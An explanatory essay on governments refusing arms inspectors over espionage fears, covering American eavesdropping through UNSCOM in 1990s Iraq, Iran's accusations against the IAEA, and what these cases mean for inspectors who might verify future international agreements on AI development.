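# Fear of espionage by inspectors as a reason for refusing access, from Iraq and Iran to artificial intelligence

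## What inspectors may see and how an inspection can leak

Arms inspectors enter another country's factories, laboratories and military bases to check whether its government is keeping an agreement about weapons. Governments have sometimes refused to let them in, and a common reason they give is that the inspectors are spies. In the 1990s Iraq accused the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) of spying. The Security Council had set up UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, reports that Iraqi officials said UNSCOM was more interested in collecting data, perhaps for hostile purposes, than in disarmament. For a time they barred American inspectors. The same dispute could arise over artificial intelligence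 (AI) if governments agree to limit its development and send inspectors to check.

A state that refuses access may be right that inspectors are passing secrets to a foreign government and still be hiding weapons, so outsiders interpreting a refusal have to judge the two questions separately. Iraq's espionage complaint was partly true, but Iraq also admitted in the mid-1990s that it had run a programme of concealment and deception.

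A compliant refusal is a refusal by a state that is not breaking the agreement. The usual rule of thumb makes little allowance for this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that verifiers could presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Without that presumption, any cheat could refuse inspection by complaining about spies. But honest parties also dislike inspection. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). An innocent host may also doubt that an inspection will clear its name. UNMOVIC concluded from its work in Iraq that proving the absence of weapons is very difficult for any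 country and in many cases impossible.

### What an inspectorate does

An inspectorate is the body that carries out inspections under an agreement. The host usually begins by declaring what it has. Inspectors then visit to check the declaration. They count items, take samples and photographs, read records, interview staff, and leave seals or cameras behind. They report to a political body, which decides what to do. Inspections can be extensive. Between November 2002 and March 2003, the UN inspectorate UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq, including palaces, Republican Guard facilities and private homes.

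Some inspectors work openly for a rival. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 treaties and found that parties to two-party agreements use each other's inspectors 95% of the time, while agreements among many states use an institution's inspectors about 47% of the time. The best-known such institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. A host knows whom a rival's inspectors serve and can prepare for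 them. An espionage charge against a neutral body's inspectors is more serious, because the host admitted them on the understanding that they served nobody else.

Governments also watch one another from outside, without needing permission, using satellites, seismographs and intercepted communications, which arms controllers call national technical means. The United States and Russia collect most of their information about each other's compliance this way and use on-site inspections to confirm data that the two sides exchange, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Defense One's *Don’t Let On-Site Inspections Go Extinct* (2020), written by former American inspectors, describes what inspectors contribute as "added ground truth". Unlike satellites, inspectors can look inside buildings and question engineers, so they learn more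 than the agreement requires.

Collateral information is whatever an inspection reveals beyond whether the state is complying. Some of it is avoidable, such as the extra detail in a photograph with too much in the frame, but inspectors cannot do their job without learning some of the rest. Iraq made its chemical shells by subtly modifying conventional ones, so UNSCOM's inspectors could not recognise the modifications until they understood how Iraq designed and manufactured ordinary munitions. They therefore needed access to arms factories in general. UNMOVIC acknowledged that inspectors who go this far risk being accused of overstepping their mandate, though without that access UNSCOM might have missed the chemical weapons.

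Inspectors also have to know where to look, and governments hold much of that knowledge. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that inspections in a society as closed as Iraq's required help from defectors and government intelligence agencies. Hatt (2001), who had spent three years as an UNSCOM commissioner working from Britain's defence ministry, likewise argues in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* that intelligence is vital and that most of it comes from individual states at first, although an inspectorate gathers more of its own over time. Barton Gellman, who covered UNSCOM for *The Washington Post*, told PBS that the commission was necessarily drawing on its members' most closely guarded techniques. An inspectorate that refused all contact with spy agencies would be considerably worse at finding weapons, although it would be easier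 to trust.

### Four routes by which an inspection leaks

Collateral information can reach a foreign government in four ways.

- An inspector who also works for a government: he or she sees the site legitimately and then reports to an employer at home.
- Equipment with a hidden function: a camera, sensor or radio that inspectors bring in collects or transmits more than the host agreed to.
- Lawful data put to another use: inspectors gather information within their mandate, and a government later uses it to plan an attack, say, or to copy a design.
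- A hacked inspectorate: an outsider steals the findings from the inspectors' computers, files or communications.

Governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's staff, which invited suspicion about them. An inspector who remains employed by the government that sent him or her is called a seconded inspector. Hatt thought it realistic to expect that intelligence analysts on loan would keep at least informal links with their home agencies. This admission carries some weight because his own ministry supplied staff to UNSCOM. He thought the links were useful for bringing in fresh information, but he advised an inspectorate to pay its analysts itself where it could. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes how a UN panel recommended in 1999, after press reports that the United States had spied through UNSCOM, that inspectors be UN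 employees wherever possible. UNMOVIC followed that recommendation, though inspectors may keep old loyalties even when their employer changes.

Equipment raised a similar problem for a similar reason. UNSCOM had no regular budget in its early years and relied largely on loans and gifts. The United States provided a U-2 surveillance aircraft, which flew in UN colours. A member state, possibly also the United States, helped with the encryption. Hatt warned that a host can credibly claim that outside technology is rigged against it. An honest inspectorate may struggle to answer, since it may not know everything a borrowed device does. UNMOVIC bought commercial satellite images and most of its own instruments, but it still accepted U-2 flights and ground-penetrating radar from member states.

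People who wanted the inspections in Iraq to succeed disagreed about whether inspectors should share lawfully gathered data with the governments that gave them intelligence. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that they should. If a government tells inspectors that a certain factory holds a certain machine, it should learn whether they found it, so that it can judge its source and send better leads next time. In the institute's view, this differs from spying, which begins when a state uses the process for missions that run contrary to the inspection or fall outside its mandate. UNMOVIC accepted intelligence from governments but gave them nothing in return. Only its chairman and its intelligence officer saw what governments supplied, according to the Washington Institute. UNMOVIC conceded that it may have received less information because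 of the one-way rule, since agencies that get no feedback have less reason to share.

The institute's distinction is ethically sound, but it gives a host little reassurance because it depends on how a government intends to use an answer, which the host cannot observe. An answer that helps an agency assess its informant also reveals what is inside the factory.

Of the ways an inspection can leak, hacking of the inspectorate is the least documented. UNMOVIC's review contains no account of a foreign service breaking into the inspectors' systems, but it does show that the inspectors were exposed. They lost track of documents, some of which were stolen, and some countries could have decrypted their messages, at considerable cost. The inspectorates accepted the risk of decryption because their priority was to keep Iraq from learning their plans, and they thought guarding against the most sophisticated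 codebreakers was less essential. They swept their offices for Iraqi listening devices. Their precautions made sense for protecting inspections from Iraq, but did much less to protect Iraq's secrets from third countries, which is the protection a compliant host would care about.

### What an AI agreement might ask inspectors to check

No treaty yet sends inspectors to check AI development, so their tasks exist only in proposals. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips over several months, and most proposals start from those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers three goals: to locate the chips, to confirm that known chips are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size, and to confirm that the model a state submits for testing is the one it trained or deployed. Inspectors could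 pursue the first by counting chips and installing cameras. Under the proposals in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), they would also read logs of chip activity and, at a developer's offices, examine training records and possibly code. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include on-site inspectors. Monitoring from outside would not suffice, because satellites reliably find only data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and locating a data centre does not reveal what it computes. If an agreement also restricted research, inspectors might need even more access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discusses automated code review and auditors who work full-time inside companies. It cites an estimate that researchers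 developed about half of the innovations in two prominent models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, which is too little computing for any known method to detect reliably.

Inspectors with such access would come near two kinds of secret, model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, often trillions of bytes in all, and anyone who copies them has the model. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models, such as architectures, training recipes and data mixtures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that companies increasingly withhold this knowledge for commercial reasons. A developer can hold weights on a few guarded servers, but algorithmic secrets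 are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some can escape through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Nobody can memorise a large model's weights, so stealing them takes a device or a break-in, but an inspector who also works for a government could remember an algorithmic secret and pass it on at home.

### Kinds of evidence

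Case records, such as inspectors' reports, memoirs and press investigations, show what a state refused and what reason it gave. They are weaker evidence of motive, and people with a stake in the outcome wrote many of them. When a regime falls and its archives open, historians can sometimes see what officials were protecting when they refused access, and whether they feared spies in private as well as in public. But governments that survive mostly keep such files closed, so the best-documented refusals may be unusual ones.

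Formal models are used to derive when a compliant state would refuse an inspection, given assumptions about what the host and the inspectorate each stand to gain or lose. This shows under what conditions a refusal is informative about whether the state is complying. How much a real government values its secrets has to be estimated from other evidence.

Treaties show which intrusions states have accepted and which limits they demanded in return, though a right that has never been used is weaker evidence than one that has. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice challenge inspections at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no member has yet requested one. Older rules are also hard to apply to AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons.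 An inspector who has identified the chips must still find out what they are used for, which is the larger task.

Laboratory experiments test whether a device or procedure can confirm one fact about a secret object while hiding the rest. A success shows only that the method withstood the attacks the experimenters tried, with the object they used. When Baker and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies for AI. Laboratory tests also cannot establish whether a government that suspects the inspectors would trust their equipment.

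## What was disclosed in 1999 about American spying through UNSCOM

American newspapers reported in January and March 1999 that the United States had eavesdropped on Iraq through UNSCOM. The reports described two separate operations. In one, UNSCOM inspectors began recording the radio traffic of Iraq's security services in 1996 to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons, and American agencies took over the work in 1998. In the other, American technicians hid antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and used them to pick up ordinary military communications. UNSCOM's chairman had approved intercepting the security services' radio traffic, but none of UNSCOM's leaders admitted having heard of the antennas.

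### How inspectors came to record Iraqi radio

Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM from 1991 to 1997, had expected a short technical job. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), he recalled assuming that Iraq would give up its weapons quickly, because it would then regain oil exports worth at least $15 billion a year. He changed his mind within a month or two. In June 1991 Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a military site while trucks left by the back gate. The inspectors chased the trucks, and the Iraqis fired over their heads. Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), an American television documentary, reports that the inspectors' photographs showed calutrons, large magnets that can enrich uranium. A year later crowds besieged a team outside the agriculture ministry in Baghdad until a man tried to stab one of the inspectors, and the Security Council did little to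 help. After that, UNSCOM began to work more like an intelligence agency.

Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marines who had joined UNSCOM in 1991, took this furthest. On a trip to Israel in 1995, he asked Israeli intelligence for radio scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry into Iraq. That August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a senior general, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons. According to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), he told the CIA that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which also guarded Saddam, ran the concealment. Ekeus approved what he called "special collection missions" in early 1996.

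*The Washington Post* explained the method on 8 January 1999 in an article by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, which Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduced. Inspectors carried the scanners and digital tape recorders on their visits, mapped the frequencies that the security services used, and recorded the coded traffic. They delivered the tapes by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The recordings included warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were on their way, and orders to hide contraband. Because analysts abroad had to decode everything first, the inspectors never learned of a warning in time to act on it. But they learned how the concealment worked, and could compare the recordings with U-2 photographs of what the Iraqis moved when a team arrived unannounced.

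Accounts differ on who supplied the scanners. The *Post* and TIME named Israel, but *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that they came from the United States. Ekeus said that the effort was multinational and that he had not wanted America to lead it. Ritter told Lynch much the same about the early years, and added that his team threw away anything it learned about Saddam's personal safety.

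Their account needs some qualification, because UNSCOM could not decode its own recordings. In a September 1996 memo, quoted in Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US*, Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA, John Deutch, that UNSCOM had carried out three of the missions since January but American agencies had denied it the resulting data. So UNSCOM ran the collection at that stage, but it already depended on foreign agencies to learn what it had collected.

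### The American takeover in 1998

Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded Ekeus in July 1997. By the end of that year, he and his colleagues feared that inspectors could be killed if the Iraqis searched them and found the scanners. British analysts had also tired of thousands of hours of tape, 99% of it useless, according to TIME. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. Agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and hid automatic receivers inside ordinary-looking objects. The receivers followed only the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency. They sent the signals through a satellite link in a neighbouring country to the NSA's headquarters in Maryland for decoding and translation.

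Press reports conflicted on some of these details. Vest and Madsen (1999), in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, noted that *The New York Times* described a single CIA spy installing the equipment, *The Wall Street Journal* described one NSA device, and *TIME* described several military agents planting bugs.

American officials said the takeover was meant to protect the inspectors. Ritter said the United States had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it alone would control the results, and that the British left when the Americans would not explain how they meant to use the data. Both explanations could be true, because a fixed receiver that sent its data only to Maryland removed the danger to inspectors and left the United States as the only government able to read the traffic.

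UNSCOM then received less than before. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones, and Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see them. Ritter told Lynch that UNSCOM had not had a single briefing by the time he resigned in August 1998. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. He had married a Russian, and the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly passed classified information to Israel. Ritter answered that his superiors and the US government had approved his dealings with Israel. Butler and Duelfer may well have received extracts that Ritter never saw.

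An Australian specialist whom Ritter brought in to work on the interceptions in July 1998 also had doubts. Ritter told Vest and Madsen that the man saw a very high volume of data, got no feedback on whether any of it was useful, and thought the work went well beyond UNSCOM's job. Only Ritter has told this story in public, but the *Post* reported on 8 January that other people at UNSCOM were worried enough that American officials arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material. One visit could not settle much, because UNSCOM still depended on American officials to decide which intercepts were relevant to disarmament.

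### The reports of January 1999

Gellman and Lynch published the first reports on 6 January 1999, three weeks after American and British aircraft began a four-day bombing campaign against Iraq. Gellman relied on unnamed confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, who said Annan had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States penetrate Saddam's security apparatus. Annan's spokesman contradicted them the same day in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), saying that Annan had "only rumours" and that the Security Council, not Annan, oversaw UNSCOM's operations. Lynch used unnamed American and UN sources but also quoted Ritter, Ekeus and Butler.

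The people who leaked the story had their own motives. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) cites several sources who said that Annan's circle wanted to be rid of Butler, whom Iraq, Russia and China all opposed. James Rubin, a State Department spokesman, publicly blamed officials on Annan's floor of the UN building for the leak. The American government confirmed the main facts within two days, so the leakers' motives give little reason to doubt them.

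On 6 January Rubin denied that the United States had worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko pointed out that this did not rule out an operation with a legitimate purpose whose results the United States also used for its own ends. By the next day officials had confirmed the radio interceptions and acknowledged that the United States had kept material unrelated to weapons, including some that might help to destabilise Saddam. They called this material a bonus and said it had proved to be of little value.

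Butler's denials went further than Washington's. He told reporters that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody or facilitated spying, and he told Lynch that the claim that he had let the Americans take over was "completely false". These denials are hard to reconcile with what American officials were saying the same week. In Frontline's *Richard Butler* he gave a narrower account that fits the other evidence better. He said he had approved gifts of people and technology to help UNSCOM get past Iraqi deception, and could not know whether others were taking advantage of them without telling him.

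### Antennas in the camera relay

On 2 March 1999 the *Post* reported the other operation. UNSCOM had installed video cameras at Iraqi weapons facilities for long-term monitoring, and staff had to drive to each site to change the tapes and batteries. Gellman told Frontline that UNSCOM wanted to watch the pictures live from Baghdad, and that the United States offered to build a chain of radio relays to carry them. The technicians who installed the relays in 1996 were covert operatives. They built in hidden antennas that could pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured units. Most of what the antennas collected had nothing to do with banned weapons.

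Relay towers are a good place for such a device. A former NSA employee told Vest and Madsen that a satellite picks up signals from such a large area that any one of them is hard to find, and that a weak signal may not reach it at all. A receiver on the ground near the source avoids both problems. UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to put up the relays, which did send pictures to Baghdad. An Iraqi official who tested the system would have found that it worked as UNSCOM said.

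The evidence for the antennas is thinner than the evidence for the radio interceptions. According to the Institute for Public Accuracy, the *Post* attributed its report to US government employees and to documents describing the classified operation, but it did not name the employees. The *Post* also reported that at least two other technicians whom the government had lent to run the camera system worked for the CIA, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* A White House spokesman, David Leavy, said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but he would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known about the operation. The State Department also declined to comment directly, according to the Arms Control Association.

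Annan, Butler and Ekeus all said they had known nothing about the operation. Ekeus told Frontline that it showed "a fatal lack of judgment". A year later, however, he said in the Yale-UN Oral History interview that he did not know if reports of an undercover operation were true, that it would have been "stupid beyond belief", and that such things belonged more to his successor's time. That last point does not fit the *Post*'s account, in which the technicians installed the antennas in 1996, while Ekeus was still in charge.

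Ritter came close to corroborating the report. In Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved* he described finding activity in Iraq that looked to him like American intelligence collection under UNSCOM's cover, without the knowledge of Ekeus, its Swedish chairman. By his account, he took this to Duelfer, the most senior American at UNSCOM, who advised him to stop looking into it or face trouble with the FBI. Ritter said he wrote a page-and-a-half memo and let the matter drop because he was "American, above all else". He refused to say whether he had found the antennas and allowed that he could have been mistaken. If he was right, Duelfer knew enough about the activity to warn him against pursuing it.

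The *Post*'s report is probably accurate. Its reporters had been right in January about an operation that officials at first denied, and the White House did not deny this one when it had the chance. The radio interceptions have been admitted, but the antennas are known only from a well-sourced press report, because no government has published the documents.

### The case for what the United States did

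American officials had a serious defence of the radio interceptions. The Security Council had called on all states to give UNSCOM every possible assistance, and Butler counted 40 or 50 that did. Some sent intelligence officers, including a senior KGB man from Russia. No UN agency employed people who could read photographs from a spy plane, so UNSCOM had to get them from states. The American connection was also public in general terms, since Ekeus had openly praised the help of American intelligence agencies by August 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

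Officials also argued that nobody could have intercepted communications about the hidden weapons without also intercepting those of Saddam's bodyguards. The units that moved weapons away from inspectors also protected the president, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Butler and Ritter, who agreed about little else by 1999, both agreed with Washington on this. Duelfer repeated the point when he told the Washington File (2002) that security services tied to Saddam's inner circle appeared to run the concealment. Officials blamed Iraq for the overlap because it had chosen to give both jobs to the same people. Ekeus had told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking weapons might yield information useful for tracking Saddam.

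Iraq was meanwhile spying on the inspectors. Ekeus said that Iraq recorded every word they spoke inside the country and that he had regarded listening to the Iraqis as a countermeasure. The inspectors also had missile parts to find. In late 1995, acting on an Israeli tip, UNSCOM sent divers into the Tigris near Baghdad, who recovered dozens of Russian long-range missile gyroscopes that Iraq had dumped there.

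This is a good defence of listening, but a much weaker one of what happened to the recordings afterwards. One intelligence official asked TIME whether Americans were supposed to put their fingers in their ears when they overheard something interesting. Ritter's team claimed to have done roughly that when it discarded information about Saddam's safety. The United States could also have given UNSCOM the full transcripts, as Israel had, and let it judge what was relevant.

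Iraq had particular reason to worry about the surplus intelligence, because the United States wanted Saddam gone. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, had said publicly that sanctions would stay until he left power. Butler conceded to Sutterlin (2001), in *Ambassador Richard Butler*, that the United States seemed to want more than the disarmament the resolutions required. A government that hoped to remove Saddam had reason to want intercepts about his guards, even if they turned out to be of little use.

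No part of this defence applies to the antennas. UNSCOM had asked for live video, and the regular army's communications were not tied to the concealment effort as the bodyguards' were. The Council asked states to assist UNSCOM, but it is hard to see how an operation its chairman knew nothing about could count as assistance.

### Iraq's bans and the December 1998 bombing

Iraq had complained of spies long before newspapers confirmed any spying. In autumn 1997 armed guards stopped a night convoy that Ritter was leading towards an office of the Special Security Organization in Baghdad. Iraq then accused the American inspectors of espionage, expelled them, and threatened to shoot down the U-2. It let them back after Russia intervened, but blocked Ritter again in January 1998 and denounced him as a spy. Iraq banned all inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, according to Arms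 Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

The radio interceptions had been going on since 1996, and the collection through the antennas had too, if the *Post* was right. Iraq's accusation was therefore partly true each time it imposed one of these restrictions. How much Iraq knew is less clear. Officials told the *Post* that the Iraqis may have suspected someone was listening, since they used code words for people and equipment over the radio. Ritter also remembered an Iraqi telling him that the United States was using his inspectors to support a coup.

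But spying cannot explain how the obstruction began. Iraqi guards were already firing over inspectors' heads in 1991, five years before UNSCOM made its first recording, and UNSCOM took up eavesdropping largely because of that obstruction. By 1998 Iraq had another possible motive. Sutterlin told Butler that Duelfer and Sergei Lavrov, Russia's ambassador to the UN, had both concluded that Iraq changed its attitude that year because it had given up hope that Washington would ever let sanctions end. Butler thought "given up hope" was too kind a phrase for a regime he believed was determined to keep its weapons, but he did not rule out the explanation. The timing alone is not enough to separate these motives, and evidence about what Iraq was protecting came only later.

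In mid-December Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. He withdrew his staff for their safety, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq from 16 to 19 December. Many later accounts wrongly say that Iraq expelled the inspectors at this point. FAIR, an American media watchdog, traced this error through repeated newspaper stories.

Several people suspected that UNSCOM's work had helped to choose the targets. Lynch observed that the bombs had hit organisations UNSCOM had been studying, including the Special Security Organization, and the home of the man who ran the concealment effort. Ritter told Frontline that after the strikes, American briefers displayed a photograph of a barracks in Tikrit that nobody had known about until his team inspected it. The bombs had landed where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept. Annan's office had hired William Arkin, a military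 analyst, in 1998 to investigate the allegations. In a passage quoted by the American blog emptywheel, he later wrote that the intercepts were good enough for targeting and that the Clinton administration could not resist acting on them.

Butler doubted it. He said the Pentagon had a vast array of information and would not have relied on any single source for something so serious. American officials admitted to TIME that the intercepts contained details about possible bombing targets, but said that these "helped us only moderately". Leavy told reporters that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used in efforts to change the regime, but this did not fully answer whether it had been used for bombing.

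The overlap between UNSCOM's interests and the targets is weak evidence, because any air campaign aimed at Saddam's security forces would have hit much the same buildings. Ritter's barracks is better evidence, but it concerns what inspectors saw on the ground, not the intercepts. It also depends on his claim that no satellite or informer had found the place first, and Butler did not think Ritter could know that. Given what the officials told TIME, it seems likely that information UNSCOM collected contributed something to the targeting, but nobody has shown publicly that a particular bomb fell because of it.

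### Which complaints the disclosures confirmed

Iraq's general charge that UNSCOM was a nest of spies contained several claims, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

- Intelligence officers served as inspectors. Ekeus, Butler and American officials all acknowledged this. The officials insisted that no American reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels. Inspectors signed agreements to keep what they learned from their governments, but when Frontline asked Butler whether they briefed those governments on returning home, he said that of course they did.
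- The United States used UNSCOM to listen to Saddam's security services, and kept some of the results for itself. American officials confirmed both points.
- American operatives misused UNSCOM's equipment to spy on the army. The *Post* reported it on good but unnamed authority, and Washington would not discuss it.
- Inspections gave cover to a coup. Ritter said that nine CIA covert operatives were on an inspection team in June 1996, when a CIA-backed plot against Saddam collapsed, and that the team was visiting sites of the same Special Republican Guard on which the plotters relied. He also said that he had no direct evidence of a link.
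- UNSCOM as a whole worked for American intelligence. The record mostly points the other way, at least until 1998. Ekeus complained to the CIA in writing, Ritter took American photographs to Israel because he found the CIA's analysis inadequate, and the CIA confiscated missile parts that he had hoped to track into Iraq.

Ritter is an important witness for several of these points, but his reliability is uneven. He told the US Senate in September 1998 that Iraq was not disarmed, and later maintained that it had been disarmed since 1995. Salon (2002) reported his charge that Butler had told him to provoke a confrontation with Baghdad as a pretext for bombing, which Butler denied. Ritter also described a White House meeting at which Butler timed an inspection to fit the bombing schedule, but Butler told Sutterlin that the meeting never took place. By 2005 Ritter had published a book accusing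 the CIA of manipulating and sabotaging the inspections. Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story* (2005) presented that accusation and noted that he had been right to doubt that Iraq still had its weapons. Officials independently confirmed much of what he said about the scanners, the takeover and his own exclusion, but his claims about other people's motives rest largely on his word.

### How UNSCOM lost its support

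The disclosures came while the Security Council was deciding whether UNSCOM should continue. Iraq had said after the bombing that it would discuss the inspectors' return only once the Council had lifted sanctions. Russia, France and China already wanted to end sanctions and rely on monitoring, and the reports strengthened their argument. Lavrov said that the *Post*'s first article justified Moscow's distrust of Butler, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Slams UNSCOM Chief*. Inter Press Service noted that the UN panel that reviewed Iraqi disarmament in early 1999 included Duelfer but left out Butler. Butler announced on 4 February that he would not seek another term, and he left on 30 June. By then, Scoblic (1999) could write of the commission's "apparent demise" in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*.

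People who had worked on the inspections disagreed about what ended UNSCOM. David Kay, who had led the early nuclear inspections, told Frontline that Iraq had undermined UNSCOM and that Ritter had effectively ended it by talking. Ritter replied that Iraq had behaved the same way for seven years without ending UNSCOM. He blamed American policy, and Butler for letting Washington make the decisions. Ekeus thought that any undercover operation had harmed UNSCOM by giving Russia and others a way to attack it.

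The bans and the bombing had already stopped the inspections, but the press reports made it very difficult to send the same organisation back. When the Council voted in December 1999 to replace UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, France, Russia and China abstained. The Washington Institute notes that the Council gave itself a much larger role in managing the new body. Even Ekeus, who had complained to the CIA about its secrecy, came under suspicion. When Annan nominated him in January 2000 to lead UNMOVIC, Russian diplomats objected that Baghdad would not accept him and that his ties to UNSCOM made him a poor choice, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The Council settled on Hans Blix instead, and UN inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after they had left.

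## Iran's accusations against the International Atomic Energy Agency

Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of serving Israeli and American intelligence. Since June 2025 they have kept its inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed. They say the agency passed scientists' names and confidential letters to Israel, and that inspectors carried hidden devices. Iran has published no proof of either claim, and no foreign official has confirmed them, whereas American officials did confirm the eavesdropping through UNSCOM. Iranian officials also say that inspection findings help attackers choose targets, and that the bombed sites are too dangerous to inspect. The fear about targets is harder to dismiss, because it could be justified even if everyone at the agency followed the rules.

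### Complaints and leaks before 2025

In January 2012 a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran's deputy ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that the killers might have used the Council's own sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists. The published list had included two senior defence ministry scientists, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, since March 2007. A bomb wounded Abbasi-Davani in 2010, and Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush in 2020. Their attackers could have identified both men from the list, without a leak from the agency.

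Abbasi-Davani later ran Iran's atomic energy organisation. In September 2012 he told the IAEA's General Conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. His evidence was that someone had blown up power lines serving the Fordow enrichment plant on 17 August and inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning. This is weak evidence, because inspectors visited Iranian plants often and any act of sabotage was likely to fall close to a visit.

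Iran has also barred inspectors without accusing them of spying. In September 2023 it withdrew its approval of several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced for Iran, according to Axios' *IAEA* (2023). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, condemned the move. Iran's foreign ministry called it retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, as ARY News' *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* reported.

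The agency has had trouble keeping its own information secret. In May 2011 diplomats said it was investigating whether Iranian officials had tampered with phones and laptops that inspectors left unattended during visits. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo posted contact details for more than a hundred experts who had worked with the agency, and demanded an inquiry into Israel's reactor at Dimona. The agency acknowledged that the details came from one of its old servers. According to the Wikipedia article *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, Grossi said in June 2025 that it was "bad" that Iran had obtained confidential agency papers.

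In these cases the suspected or known intruders were Iran or people hostile to Israel, which makes it awkward for Iran to present itself as the victim. But if Iran could obtain the agency's papers, Israel's intelligence services probably could too, without help from anyone inside the agency.

### The documents that Iran published in June 2025

In early June 2025 Iran announced that its intelligence services had captured a large archive of Israeli nuclear documents. On 10 June the semi-official Fars news agency quoted an unnamed Iranian intelligence source as saying the documents showed that the IAEA had been sending Tehran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence through secret channels, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran — intelligence source*. The source also alleged that the IAEA had disclosed the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.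 In July Ebrahim Rasouli, an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament, accused IAEA director general Rafael Grossi on Lebanese television of personally disclosing the names, and said Iran would no longer let him into the country, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025).

Iran does seem to have captured some material. Grossi said on 9 June that it "seems to refer" to Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the agency monitors. The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site* described this as the first acknowledgement from outside Tehran. Grossi's statement did not show whether the archive contained Iranian letters.

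The Iranian outlet IranView24 published a first batch of documents on the night of 11 to 12 June. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* describes them. One was an Israeli request to meet Grossi, made when he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate their nuclear exports. Another was an exchange between Merav Zafary-Odiz, Israel's envoy to the IAEA, and someone called Ali at the University of Washington. IranView24 said Ali represented the IAEA but did not substantiate the claim.

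Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* found that the emails were about an academic panel in November 2020. Zafary-Odiz was uncomfortable about sitting beside a scholar who would discuss Israel's nuclear programme while she ignored the subject. In the documents, the Jerusalem Post found already public records of Grossi's visits to Israel, letters arranging routine consultations, and personal emails that Iran may have obtained by hacking. It found no sign that Grossi had abandoned his neutrality.

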